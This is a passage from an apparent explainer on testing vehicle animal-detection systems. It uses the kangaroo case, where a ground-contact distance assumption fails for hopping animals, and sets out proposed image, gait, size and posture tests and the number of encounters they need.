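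The engineers can do the first test before anyone travels to Australia. They start with a picture of a moose whose distance they know from lidar, then move the animal up and leave its shadow on the road. With the camera from the earlier example, lifting the feet by 0.4 m at 30 m takes a shift of 13 pixels. A system that relies on foot height will estimate 42 m, while one that doesn't will stay near 30 m. As a control, the engineers should also cut the moose out and paste it back in the same place.

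Tests should cover several heights, because the size of the error depends on how high the animal hops. An animal that stays in the air for t seconds rises by about gt²/8, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 0.4-second hop therefore reaches about 0.2 m, and a 0.8-second hop about 0.8 m. The feet rise further if the animal folds its legs.

The gait test needs recordings of real kangaroos, or at least realistic tracks. If an animal stops abruptly when the software expects it to keep moving at 8 m/s, the predicted position half a second later will be 4 m off. Lidar can supply the true positions, so that errors in estimating distance can be separated from errors in predicting the animal's path.

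Body size affects how early a car can react. Suppose the detector needs an animal to be 33 pixels tall in the image. With the same camera, it can detect a 2 m moose at 60 m, but a 1 m kangaroo only at 30 m. A car at 80 km/h that starts braking within a tenth of a second needs about 33 m to stop, so it would hit the kangaroo. Engineers could repeat the test with a moose calf or a sheep as tall as the kangaroo. If the system detects that animal at 45 m but the kangaroo only at 30 m, size alone can't explain the difference.

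For the posture test, 60 separate encounters without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. Testing each of four postures in daylight, at dusk and at night would therefore take at least 720 encounters. Consecutive frames of one kangaroo don't count as separate encounters.

This analysis uses hindsight. Anyone who has heard of Volvo's experience will put foot contact first in a list of assumptions. Engineers who hadn't heard of it could also list a dark coat, a short tail, an animal travelling alone and dozens of others, most of which might be harmless.

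Engineers can rely less on luck if they start from the software's outputs and work out what must be true for each one, such as distance or speed, to be correct. The formula Z = fh/d gives the right distance only if the lowest visible point of the animal is on the ground and the road is level. Engineers can therefore find the foot-contact assumption without knowing anything about kangaroos. A learned network has no such formula to read, so they would have to find its rule by experiment, as van Dijk and de Croon did.

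Recordings from the home region might also reveal the problem. Moose sometimes jump ditches and fences, so searching the Swedish data for large distance errors could turn up a few airborne moose. Such jumps are rare, so they would not show up in the average error.

### Cues that people found in advance

Volvo discovered the kangaroo problem before it introduced driverless cars in Australia, but the public accounts don't show that anyone had predicted that using the ground as a reference would cause errors in judging distance. The case is good evidence for testing with local animals, but it doesn't show that listing the system's assumptions would have been enough to find the problem.

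Van Dijk and de Croon came closer to identifying a vehicle cue without going to a new region. Their finding about vertical position implies that a jumping animal would seem farther away than it is, but they didn't test one, and their paper appeared two years after the ABC interview.

The audits have also uncovered surprising cues, such as the use of dog breeds to recognize dog sleds, but Prabhu and colleagues didn't test whether that cue failed in a particular region. Subbaswamy and colleagues compared an estimate with results from a new place, but their work concerned hospital tests, and they already knew which variable had changed. There seems to be no clear public example of anyone identifying a regional animal cue from a model and its original data, predicting where it would fail, and then confirming the failure there.
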